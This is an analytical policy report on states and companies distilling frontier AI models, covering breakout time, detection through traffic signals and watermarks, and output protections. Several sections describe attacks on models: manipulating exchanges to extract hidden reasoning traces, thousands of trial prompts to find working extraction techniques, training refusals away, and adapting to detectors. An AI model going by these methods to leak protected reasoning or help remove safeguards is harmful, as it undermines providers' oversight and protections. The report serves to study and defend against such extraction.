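In June 2026, the US suspended foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for about three weeks (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A ministry that had moved its work to one of these models would have needed a substitute immediately. A 16-month-old student model could probably have kept routine services running, but not the work that needed the newest model. In a longer cut-off, the student model would matter more because the state could keep improving it.

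A government that uses someone else's model also reveals a good deal to whoever runs it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a review of 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions". The review found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. One researcher had used Claude to help write quarterly progress reports on a state programme, and had told it to keep some descriptions vague. Anthropic argues that this kind of visibility can give governments early warning of dangerous research. A recipient state might not welcome that visibility, and it would have to take on trust any provider's promise to store no data.

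A distilled model also makes further training easier to keep private. Customers who fine-tune a hosted model normally have to send the provider their training data. A state that holds the weights can train on classified documents without sending them to a provider. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, describes this as a path "from model access to lasting capacity" and notes documented Chinese state use of DeepSeek and Qwen models.

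However, a downloaded open-weight model offers the same control without distillation. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best of these models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. For a state that has such a model, distillation mainly improves performance in particular subjects and gives its engineers practice in training models.

### Safeguards stay with the provider

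Providers protect a hosted model mainly by training it to refuse certain requests and by running classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The classifiers stay on the provider's servers, so distillation doesn't copy them. The distilled model may learn some refusals from its training examples, but its developer chooses those examples and can train the refusals away. Anthropic reports that Claude's safeguards do not transfer when another laboratory distils it. Kratsios warned in an April 2026 memorandum that distillation lets foreign actors deliberately strip out security protocols, ASIS International reports. According to Fox News, Anthropic had argued in February that foreign laboratories could then pass unprotected capabilities to military, intelligence and surveillance agencies.

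The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, evaluated one suspected student in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI found that the open-weight model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. CAISI adds that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

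The developer of a student model can build new safeguards for it. Z.ai added request screening, monitoring and refusal training to GLM-5.3, the next version, although critics told Baptista and Chen that such safeguards become harder to enforce once others can download and alter the model. A recipient state could add similar safeguards to a model it kept to itself. The provider would then have to rely on the recipient's own rules, whereas it can enforce its rules directly on a model it hosts.

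### How much of the teacher's ability carries over

In 2023 the evidence suggested that imitation was mostly superficial. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the fine-tuned models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. On more targeted tests, however, the models closed little or none of their gap with ChatGPT in tasks that the training data didn't cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's style better than its factual accuracy, and the paper concluded that developers would gain more from building better base models.

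Kratsios took a similar view in an April 2026 memorandum. He conceded that distilled models can appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks, but said they do not replicate the originals' full performance (Defense One, 2026). He also called distillation a fragile foundation that should give developers little confidence in their models' reliability (Axios). A Stanford report had just found that the gap between the best US and Chinese models had "effectively closed" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). Kratsios's claim and the Stanford finding could both be true if the tests used to compare the models no longer separate the best ones.

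Base models are far stronger than they were in the 2023 experiments, students now train on reasoning traces as well as chat answers, and developers follow distillation with large amounts of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's students made large gains on hard mathematics and programming tests, which would have been surprising in 2023. The advice about base models still applies, as does the warning against judging a student by its best subjects.

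CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how uneven the match can be. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry suggested the model might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so those two are the most useful comparison. The scores are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 |
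| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench (developing exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 matches its alleged teachers on mathematics and comes close on science, but it scores about half as high as GPT-5.5 on PortBench and ExploitBench. The mathematics test barely separates the three models, because they all answered nearly everything correctly. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so a developer can't have trained on its questions. GLM-5.2's other scores might therefore be high because Z.ai prepared for well-known tests. But the gap is just as wide on ExploitBench, which is public, so long tasks with many dependent steps are probably also harder to copy than answers to exam questions. The comparison can't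 establish what distillation transfers, because nobody outside Z.ai knows how much of GLM-5.2's ability came from it.

CAISI also tested other accused developers' models and found them behind American ones. In 2025 it judged that DeepSeek's models trailed in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST, its parent agency. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot released it that November. DeepSeek V4, from spring 2026, trailed the US frontier by eight months, according to Digital Watch's report on CAISI's evaluation.

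The White House says Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Fable. SCSP cites an ECI of 158 for K3 and 163 for Fable 5, a gap of about four months at the usual rate of progress. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a much wider gap in hacking. On ExploitBench's 41 tasks, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

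Yet K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two strongest models in earlier tests. If K3's true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of including at least one success. Real attackers can't make 20 attempts without consequences, and the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Still, a state that can run a weaker model without limits may get help with tasks that the stronger supplied model would refuse.

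Whether distillation transfers a renounced capability therefore depends on how the agreement defines that capability. A recipient that has promised not to hold a model that can attack weakly defended networks might break that promise by training a good student model. If it has instead renounced any general model as good as the provider's best, distillation alone is unlikely to produce one. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, similarly distinguishes distillation from theft. Someone who steals a model's weights gets its capabilities without having to train it, whereas distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of building its own model.

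### Dangerous abilities from harmless answers

A provider that refuses dangerous questions may still pass dangerous abilities to a student model. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic argues that reasoning ability drives performance on nearly every task, so a student that learns to reason better from ordinary coding or analysis can apply that ability elsewhere. The report gives no scores for the finding and doesn't name the models, so the size of the effect is unknown.

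An experiment with older models suggests that the subject of the answers still matters a lot. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless answers from a safeguarded model could close about 40% of an open model's capability gap in one hazardous field, but that answers from more distant fields helped much less. The finding by He and colleagues that distillation in mid-training improved reasoning but worsened factual recall is consistent with this. Ordinary answers probably help a student model most where its base model already has the relevant knowledge but uses it badly, and least where success depends on obscure facts or practical experience.

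Safeguards can still make a particular subject harder to distil. Anthropic says Zhipu (Z.ai) tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity before releasing GLM-5.3, and gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's staff switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. A recipient state with only one supplied model would have fewer alternatives, though it could also use open-weight models as teachers.

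### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state that abandons its promise would need to reach the renounced capability. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it usually means the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb. Breakout time can be much longer than the domestic lag. A state 16 months behind could need far more than 16 months to make the same progress, because it may have fewer chips and researchers than the provider had.

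Suppose the renounced capability is a model as good as the provider's best on the day the promise ends. A rough formula for the breakout time $B$, in months, is

$$B = s + \frac{L}{r}$$

Here $s$ is the time the state needs to set up a development programme, $L$ is its domestic lag on that day, and $r$ is how fast it then improves relative to the provider's past pace. If a state needs 12 months to rebuild laboratories it had closed, has a domestic lag of 24 months, and then improves at half the provider's past pace, its breakout time is 12 + 24/0.5 = 60 months.

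Now suppose the same state has been distilling. Its domestic lag is 16 months, and it needs only 3 months to set up because it already has a team and working software. Its breakout time is 3 + 16/0.5 = 35 months. Of the 25 months saved, 16 come from the better starting model and 9 from the experienced team. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an inspector who looked only for a finished student model could miss much of the change.

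Chips can matter even more. If a chip shortage cut the state's pace to a quarter of the provider's, the breakout time would be 3 + 16/0.25 = 67 months, longer than in the example without distillation. If the state had instead renounced whatever counts as the frontier at the time, it would never catch up at either pace while the provider kept advancing.

Distillation hardly changes the breakout time for a training-compute limit, such as the 10^27 FLOP limit in Forethought's draft, because a state's ability to exceed the limit depends mostly on its chips.

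GLM-5.3 suggests how quickly a prepared developer can add a specific ability. Z.ai released it in August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2, using the same base model, and credited the gains to later training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and between 21% and 24% for GLM-5.2 in the two government assessments. Those assessments used their own set-up, so the actual increase from GLM-5.2 may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

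A recipient doesn't need to train a student model while the agreement is in force. It could save the supplied model's answers as ordinary government records, keep a suitable open-weight model on its servers, and start fine-tuning on the day it abandons its promise. Until then, there would be no distilled model for an inspector to find. At the scale worked out earlier, fine-tuning would take less than a day on a thousand chips. Testing and reinforcement learning would take longer, and the saved answers would gradually lose value as open-weight models improved.

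### The supplied model as a research assistant

A state can also use the supplied model to do AI research. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to advance research on model architecture (the design of the network), in addition to the help it allegedly got with training software and environments.

A supplied model used as a research assistant contributes tools and ideas that engineers use to train a new model. For example, it might write software that keeps a thousand chips busy, which the engineers could then use to train a model entirely on text written by people. A ban on training with the supplied model's outputs would not stop this, because none of those outputs would be in the training data.

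Training environments are still a grey area, because a student can learn from tests the teacher wrote without training on the teacher's answers. Zhipu allegedly had Claude write solutions as well as tasks and tests, and a student trained on those solutions would be learning from Claude's outputs.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much this helps an outside developer. Toner describes the leading companies as relying more and more on their own models to automate their work, so they clearly find it useful. Toner also reports that many AI researchers and chief executives think this could lead to a runaway feedback loop, in which better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. A recipient with a 9-month supply lag would have roughly the assistant that the provider's staff had 9 months earlier, or a somewhat better one if the provider releases its models late. The recipient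 would still need chips to test the assistant's ideas.

In the formula for breakout time, an AI research assistant shortens the set-up period and speeds up later progress. The provider would presumably end access when the state broke its promise, but the state would keep the software, the training environments and everything its engineers had learned. It could then use its distilled model as a weaker replacement for the assistant.

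## Can a provider detect that its model is being distilled?

A provider can try to detect distillation as it happens, by looking for unusual patterns in requests, or afterwards, by testing a suspect model for traces of the provider's own outputs. Looking for patterns works fairly well against companies that covertly collect answers on a huge scale, but it would work badly against a recipient state, because the state's ordinary traffic would contain most of the same patterns. Testing the suspect model could still work, but only if someone outside the state can get access to it.

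### Signs in the traffic

The near-identical prompts that Anthropic described in February 2026 can look harmless individually. The example it published instructs Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, a request an ordinary business might well make. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

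Requests for reasoning are another sign, since a distiller who can't get the hidden reasoning trace may try to get the model to write out its reasoning in the visible answer. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed and write it out step by step. Anthropic has since built classifiers to detect such requests and tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts.

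The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI focuses more on how customers use their accounts. It advises providers to compare each customer's usage with what the customer pays for, and to watch for new accounts that reach maximum usage immediately. CyberInsider, a security news site, reports that the advisory's warning signs also include round-the-clock automated activity and accounts shared across several internet addresses. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) also lists similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on one topic.

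All of these signs can have innocent explanations. A company that translates product descriptions may send near-identical prompts all night, and a research group that tests models may send thousands of hard mathematics problems in an afternoon. SecureWorld warns that rules based on behaviour can wrongly flag such customers and also miss real distillers. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body, notes that developers sometimes authorise distillation, for example to adapt a model for the life sciences. A provider therefore also needs to know what each customer is allowed to do.

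Small campaigns are much harder to find than large ones. *RAPID* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper about protecting image generators, argues that a distiller working below industrial scale is difficult to distinguish from a normal user, and that a distiller who knows how a detector works can adapt to it. Spread over three months, the s1 team's 59,029 questions would come to about 650 requests a day, which is unremarkable for a small software firm.

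It is also hard to know how well traffic detection works, because a provider can investigate the accounts it flags and count the false alarms, but it can't count the distillers it missed. Published figures such as Anthropic's 16 million exchanges are therefore minimums.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to distillers. Its detector flags 99% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It then flags 9,900 distillers and 99,900 innocent accounts (1% of 9,990,000). The share of flags that are right is

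$$\frac{9{,}900}{9{,}900 + 99{,}900} \approx 9\%$$

If the provider closed every flagged account, ten of every eleven closed accounts would belong to innocent customers. The false alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would add only 100 correct flags. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.01% would leave 999 innocent accounts flagged, and about 91% of flags would then be correct. In practice, cutting false alarms this far usually means missing more distillers.

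As of September 2026, Anthropic says on its support pages that distillation is one of three categories in which its safety classifiers have their lowest false positive rates. The company is confident enough to charge customers for distillation requests that it blocks before Claude has written anything. But it doesn't give the rate, and the example shows that a rate that sounds low can still be too high.

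The harm from a false alarm depends on how the provider handles suspected distillation requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it altered responses to these requests without telling the user. It apologised in June 2026 after researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations, WinBuzzer (2026) reports. Anthropic now visibly redirects suspected requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so innocent customers can see when they have been flagged, but distillers can also learn which requests trigger the classifier. The visible version may produce more false positives while Anthropic improves it, according to WinBuzzer.

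### Combining evidence from linked accounts

A provider can do much better by judging groups of accounts together. Suppose the same 10 million accounts form 2 million groups of five, each linked by a shared payment card or internet address, and that 2,000 of these groups belong to distillers. The provider keeps the same detector but acts only when it flags at least three accounts in a group. The chance of three or more false alarms among five innocent accounts is

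$$\binom{5}{3}(0.01)^3(0.99)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.01)^4(0.99) + (0.01)^5 \approx 0.00001$$

About 20 of the 1,998,000 innocent groups would reach the threshold, along with nearly all of the 2,000 distilling groups. About 99% of the provider's accusations would now be right, up from 9%, although the detector is no better.

The calculation assumes that false alarms on linked accounts are independent, which is too optimistic. If five accounts belong to one translation company and run the same job every night, the detector will probably flag all of them or none. Pooling would then help much less, and in the worst case not at all. It helps most when the accounts provide different kinds of evidence, such as a shared payment card, synchronised timing and prompts that fit together into one large dataset.

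The links can also be misleading. A provider that treats a whole proxy network as one suspect will include the network's unrelated customers, who may only have wanted cheap access to a chatbot. Conversely, Moonshot's campaign used several types of account, which Anthropic says made it harder to recognise as one operation.

Distillers also split their requests among several providers, so each sees only part of the campaign. The advisory therefore recommends that model developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare their evidence. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. But SecureWorld points out that competing companies have no established mechanism for sharing evidence at the scale the advisory recommends, and that the advisory doesn't specify who would organise it or what legal protection participants would have.

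### How a watermark gets into a student

When a provider suspects that a finished model was distilled from its own, its best test works only if it watermarked its model's answers as they were generated. An output watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's text that someone with a secret key can test for. One widely studied method comes from a 2023 paper by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before the model writes each token, a formula combines the last few tokens with the secret key and divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The program that runs the model then adds a small bonus to the raw score of every green token.

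The lists change with the preceding tokens, so the text doesn't overuse a fixed set of words that a reader might notice. But a long passage contains more green tokens than chance would produce, and anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

A student that imitates these answers picks up part of the bonus, so after the same few tokens it is also slightly more likely to choose the green ones. Sander and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 and called watermarked text "radioactive", because it leaves a weaker but detectable trace of the watermark in a model trained on it.

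Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a simple test. The verifier takes $n$ pieces of text and has the suspect model continue each one by a single token. It then calculates $g$, the average probability that this token is green. If the green list always contains a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, a model that has never trained on marked text should average about $\gamma$, because its predictions have nothing to do with the key. When $g$ is higher than $\gamma$, the test gives

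$$p = \exp\big(-2n(g-\gamma)^2\big)$$

This is an upper limit on the probability that a model that was not distilled from the provider's would score at least $g$ by luck. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the suspect model picks green tokens 52% of the time. With 1,000 tokens, $p$ is about 0.45, which is no evidence of distillation. With 10,000, it is about 0.0003. If the suspect model picks green tokens only 51% of the time, the verifier needs 40,000 tokens to get the same result, because halving the excess over 50% quadruples the number of tokens required.

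A verifier with the suspect model's weights can read the probabilities directly. A verifier with only API access must usually sample a token for each piece of text and check whether it is green. Sampling adds noise, so the test needs more queries to be equally convincing.

A low $p$ means that the suspect's predictions are related to the key, so marked text almost certainly got into its training data. It doesn't show that anyone put the text there deliberately, because the developer may have picked up marked answers by accident in a web crawl. A strong signal is better evidence of deliberate collection than a faint one, but no one has established a level that separates deliberate from accidental collection.

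### Making the watermark easier to learn

The standard watermark has to be fairly strong for a student to learn it, and a strong watermark makes the teacher's answers worse. One reason is that the watermark gives every green token the same bonus, including tokens that would make no sense in the sentence. Xu and colleagues changed the bonus to favour the tokens a student is most likely to learn.

Their method uses a small "proxy" model in place of the unknown student. If the proxy gives token $t$ a probability of $q_t$, and $L$ is the total probability it gives to all green tokens, the adjustment to that token's score is proportional to

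$$\Delta_t = \begin{cases} q_t(1-L) & \text{if } t \text{ is green}\\ -q_tL & \text{if } t \text{ is red}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the proxy assigns a probability of 60% to "therefore", 30% to "so" and 10% to "hence", and that "therefore" and "hence" are green. $L$ is then 0.7, so "therefore" gets +0.18, "hence" gets +0.03 and "so" gets −0.21. The standard method would give "therefore" and "hence" the same bonus and leave "so" unchanged. Under the new method, a word to which the proxy assigns a probability near zero gets almost no bonus, so the teacher is less likely to write nonsense.

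Xu and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 3-billion-parameter students on school mathematics, dialogue and programming. For the main detection test, they fine-tuned 100 students on marked mathematics answers and another 100 on unmarked ones. The most realistic version of the test used a student from a different model family than the proxy, gave the verifier only sampled outputs, and tested the student on text it hadn't trained on.

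| | New fingerprint | Standard watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Marked students detected | 55% | 24% |
| Unmarked students wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher's accuracy with the mark | 67% | 66% |

The new method detected more than twice as many distilled students for about the same loss of teacher accuracy, but it still missed 45% of them, and the loss was large. The teacher solved around 80% of the problems with a weaker version of the same fingerprint, so the version that gave 55% detection lowered its accuracy by at least about 13 percentage points. Few customers would accept that loss across all their answers.

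The absence of false alarms also leaves their true rate uncertain. When none of 100 innocent models fails a test, the rate could still be as high as about 3%. At 55% detection, a verifier that tests 200 models, 10 of them distilled, would expect to catch five or six of the distilled ones. With a 3% false alarm rate, it would also expect to wrongly accuse about six of the other 190. If it accused a model only when $p$ was below 0.001, it should expect at most about 0.2 false accusations among the 190, but it would also catch fewer of the distilled models.

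Both kinds of mark faded as Xu and colleagues mixed more unmarked answers into the students' training data. This is a serious weakness if a provider marks only the answers it gives to suspicious customers, since a distiller will usually have other data. The provider would also have to identify those customers from their traffic, so any mistakes in identifying them would lead it to mark the wrong answers.

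A distiller can also rewrite the answers before training on them. Recent research cited in *Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting can remove a pattern in the choice of words while keeping the knowledge the student is supposed to learn. Wang and colleagues doubt more generally that ordinary watermarks reliably survive retraining. The experiments with text partly justify that doubt, since watermarks can survive fine-tuning but leave a trace weak enough that a determined distiller could probably hide it.

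### A habit as a watermark

Yang and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of rewriting by marking the model's behavior rather than its word choice. They gave the teacher a hidden instruction to end its answers with a follow-up question about the user's purpose or situation. A student trained on enough of these answers should develop the same habit without being given the instruction.

Their first experiment used a 9-billion-parameter teacher and a 0.8-billion-parameter student, both from the Qwen family. After training on marked answers, the student ended 450 of 452 test answers (99.56%) with a question mark. A student trained on ordinary answers did so 23 times (5.09%). Anyone who saw a few dozen answers from each student could tell the two apart.

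The main experiment was a harder test because the teacher and students came from different model families. Yang and colleagues trained 63 Gemma, OLMo and Qwen students on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They varied the kind of mark, how often it appeared, and whether they had paraphrased the users' questions. Another model judged 561 answers from each student. Gemma students showed the marks at 88.9% of the teacher's own rate, OLMo students at 80.9% and Qwen students at 45.2%. Marks that appeared in about a fifth of the training answers also carried over reliably.

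Users seemed to mind the marked answers very little. In a test with 20 people, ratings for marked answers were within 0.22 points of those for ordinary answers. The sample is small, but an extra question at the end of an answer is clearly less harmful than wrong arithmetic.

The drawback is that many chatbots ask follow-up questions, and a developer might train its model to do so because users like it. Yang and colleagues used students without any assistant training because an existing chatbot might already have a similar habit, but a real suspect will usually have had a lot of such training. The green-list test has a secret key, so a verifier can calculate how likely an innocent model is to pass by luck. The verifier can't calculate this for a habit, so it has to compare the suspect with similar models known to be innocent, if it can find any.

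Yang and colleagues also tested only paraphrased questions and left rewritten answers for future work. The extra questions are much easier to notice than a slight preference for green tokens, and a distiller who noticed them could remove them. The habit is probably most useful as evidence alongside a watermark with a key, since a distiller might remove one and overlook the other.

### Tests that need no watermark

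If the provider never marked its answers, it can still look for similarities between the suspected model and its own, such as recurring phrases, answer layouts or unusual mistakes. The security company that suspected GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had no published watermark to test for. Yang and colleagues accept that such accidental similarities can corroborate a case, but say they can't replace a deliberate mark.

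Similarity has become weaker evidence of distillation as AI-generated text has spread. The public web contains answers from many models, so a model can pick up Claude's or ChatGPT's habits even if its developer never used either. Developers also train on one another's open-weight models. If a Chinese company distilled Claude and published the resulting model, and a recipient state then fine-tuned it, the state's model could resemble Claude even though the state had never saved any of Claude's answers. A watermark key used only for that state's supply would help distinguish this case from direct distillation by the state, because older Claude outputs wouldn't carry that watermark.

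A provider can also test whether a suspect model trained on particular pieces of text, which researchers call membership inference. A model often assigns a slightly higher probability to text from its training data than to new text, but the difference is usually too small to use. According to surveys that Xu and colleagues cite, most methods do little better than chance on the huge datasets used to train language models from scratch. Asking the suspect model to reproduce a provider's answer word for word is also inconclusive, because models can fail to reproduce text they trained on and can sometimes complete passages they never trained on.

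### A whole country's traffic

A provider should expect to see most signs of covert distillation even when a state uses its model lawfully. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| Sign of a covert distiller | Lawful source in a recipient state |
|---|---|
| Very high volume | Hospitals, schools and tax offices that all use one model |
| Thousands of near-identical prompts | Officials who fill in the same template for each case |
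| Many accounts with one payer | A government that buys access centrally |
| Activity at all hours | Overnight processing of records |
| New accounts at maximum usage | A ministry that moves a whole department to the model in one day |
| Requests for full reasoning | Courts and auditors that must explain decisions |

Pooling linked accounts, which works so well against covert distillers, would also lose much of its value, because all the accounts are already linked to the same government. The provider knows who the customer is and needs to find out what the government does with the answers, which is much harder to learn from traffic.

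The requests needed for distillation would also be a tiny part of the total. DeepSeek trained its student models on about 800,000 examples, which would be roughly 0.02% of the country's requests over a year, using the earlier, invented figure of 10 million a day. Using the supplied model as a grader would take more requests. R1-Zero's training involved over five million attempts. If the supplied model judged each attempt once, that would equal about half a day's national traffic, or less than 1% of the traffic if spread over two months.

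If the recipient trained only on saved copies of ordinary answers, it wouldn't have to send any extra requests. The provider would receive the same requests whether the copies went into a training set or an archive, so no detector that looks only at traffic could find this kind of distillation. The provider could find only the extra requests, such as bulk grading, synthetic exercises or deliberate attempts to extract hidden reasoning.

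Blocking suspicious requests would still affect lawful users. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.01% of requests would interrupt 1,000 lawful requests every day. Some would come from hospitals and courts, and the government could reasonably complain that it wasn't getting the access it had been promised.

Many government users would also refuse to let a foreign provider store their requests. A provider could ask for less, such as the number, timing and length of each agency's requests. These records would reveal a sudden increase or a job that ran all night, but not whether the prompts were tax cases or exercises for training another model. Alternatively, the classifier could run inside the recipient's own network and report only totals. The state would then need to be sure that the classifier wasn't leaking secrets, and the provider that every request had passed through it.

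Moving the supplied model to the recipient's territory need not make detection harder if the provider's staff still run the machines. If the recipient runs them, the provider may lose its watermarks as well as its logs. The green-list bonus comes from the software that selects each token, and the follow-up questions come from a hidden instruction. An operator with full control of the machines could switch off either. To prevent this, the provider would have to put the software in hardware that the operator couldn't alter, or train the mark into the model.

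With commercial customers, a provider can put a strong mark on the few answers it suspects will be used for distillation and leave the rest alone. A provider that keeps control of the software it supplies to a recipient state would have no reliable way to pick out suspicious answers, so it would have to mark all of them. At the strength that Xu and colleagues tested, this would make the model noticeably worse at mathematics for the whole country. A much fainter mark might be acceptable, but the state's engineers could weaken it further by mixing answers from open-weight models into the training data.

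Finally, a provider can only test for a watermark if it has access to the suspected student model. Most of the Chinese companies accused of distillation publish their models or sell access to them, so American companies can query them as often as they like. A recipient state could secretly keep its student model on a closed government network. If it only stored answers to train on in a later breakout, there would be no student model to test until the breakout had begun.

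### What a verifier would need

An outside verifier could considerably improve the chances of detection, but it would need complete usage records showing which agency sent each request, when, and through which system. It would also need to read a sample of the requests. The recipient might accept an independent body that reported only its findings to the provider more readily than it would accept the provider's own staff.

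To test a domestic model, the verifier would at least need to send it a large number of queries. Suppose half of all tokens are green and the suspect model produces them 52% of the time. Reaching $p = 0.001$ would take about 8,600 pieces of text. At 50.5%, it would take about 138,000. Even the larger number would be manageable in a cooperative inspection, since each query can be short and needs only a one-token reply. Access to the weights would make the test more precise and make it harder for the state to connect the verifier to a different model that was not distilled.

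Access to the training data would help a verifier even more. Xu and colleagues found much stronger signals when they tested students on the exact text used to train them, often even when only a small share of that text was watermarked. A verifier with the data could also look for the watermark in the text itself, which is easier than detecting its faint trace in a student. The same check would work on stored answers before anyone had trained on them. However, finding the supplied model's answers in a training set would be much better evidence of distillation than finding them in an archive, which would prove nothing because a state may lawfully keep millions of them as ordinary records.

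Someone would also have to hold the secret key. If the recipient had it, its engineers could find and remove the mark. If only the provider had it, the recipient would have to trust the provider's accusation. The provider could try many keys after seeing the suspect model's outputs and report only the most incriminating result. With 1,000 keys, an innocent model would be expected to produce up to one p-value below 0.001 by chance. The provider could avoid this suspicion by depositing the key with an independent verifier before supplying the first answer. The verifier could then test every model with that key alone.

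All of these tests require the verifier to know which models, datasets and computers exist. Watermarks can help show where a declared model's training data came from, but they can't reveal an undeclared model. To find one, the verifier would need the right to inspect the recipient's data centres as well as its use of the supplied model.

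## Can a model's outputs be made less useful for training?

An anti-distillation measure changes what a model returns so that its outputs are less useful as training data. It takes effect before anyone trains on the outputs, so a provider may be able to weaken a student model even if inspectors never find it. Most measures also make the outputs less useful to lawful users, because a human reader needs many of the same things from an answer as a student model does. The mildest measures leave out data that few people look at, and the most intrusive change the wording of the answer.

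### Hiding probabilities and reasoning

The probability that the model gave each token is the easiest output to withhold, and many providers already withhold it. This doesn't affect people who chat with the model, but developers can no longer use the probabilities to judge how sure the model is. If a recipient state's medical regulator wanted such a check, it could accept a coarser one, such as a rating of low, medium or high. That rating carries at most 1.6 bits of information per answer, whereas full token probabilities give a distiller a number for every token in the vocabulary at every step.

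Reasoning traces matter more, and both Anthropic and OpenAI already replace them with summaries. In Anthropic's version, the customer's software gets a coded reference to the trace and sends it back with the next message. Claude can then continue from its earlier reasoning, which the customer can't read.

Distillers responded by trying to get the models to disclose the traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one such effort, which the company first saw in early July 2026. The operators obtained the model's protected reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with it, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also recovered traces that Claude should only have summarised. One developer sent Claude more than 12,000 trial requests, each using a different technique, then used the few that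 worked in a larger campaign.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported large improvements. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the number of extracted reasoning tokens was "10 to 100 times lower", the same range as its estimated 90 to 99 percent cut in harvested data. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

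How much a success rate of 0.2% hinders a distiller depends on how many traces the distiller needs. At a 54% success rate, collecting the roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for its own students takes about 1.5 million requests. At 0.2% it takes 400 million, more than twice the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over three months. But a set of 1,000 traces, which was enough for s1, would take only 500,000 requests. These figures also assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which probably overstates the protection, because a technique that works once may keep working until the provider notices it.

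Anthropic's figures measure how much text distillers get, but a student model's ability doesn't fall in proportion to the text lost. Cutting 800,000 traces by 99% would leave 8,000, still eight times the size of the s1 set. Anonymous sources partly blame these safeguards for the delay to Z.AI's next model, which is some evidence that the loss hinders distillers in practice.

Hiding a model's reasoning also leaves much of its work visible. When a coding agent fixes a bug, the customer gets its commands, edits and test results, because those are what the customer is paying for. A student model can be trained on that record without the hidden reasoning.

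For a recipient state, the main drawback of summaries would be weaker accountability. If a court has to decide whether an automated benefits decision was lawful, a summary is a poor substitute for the full reasoning trace. The provider could store the full traces and release individual ones when a case required it. A thousand released traces would match the s1 training set in size, but they would be much less useful for training because they would all be about disputed benefit claims.

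### Fixing the conversation and switching models

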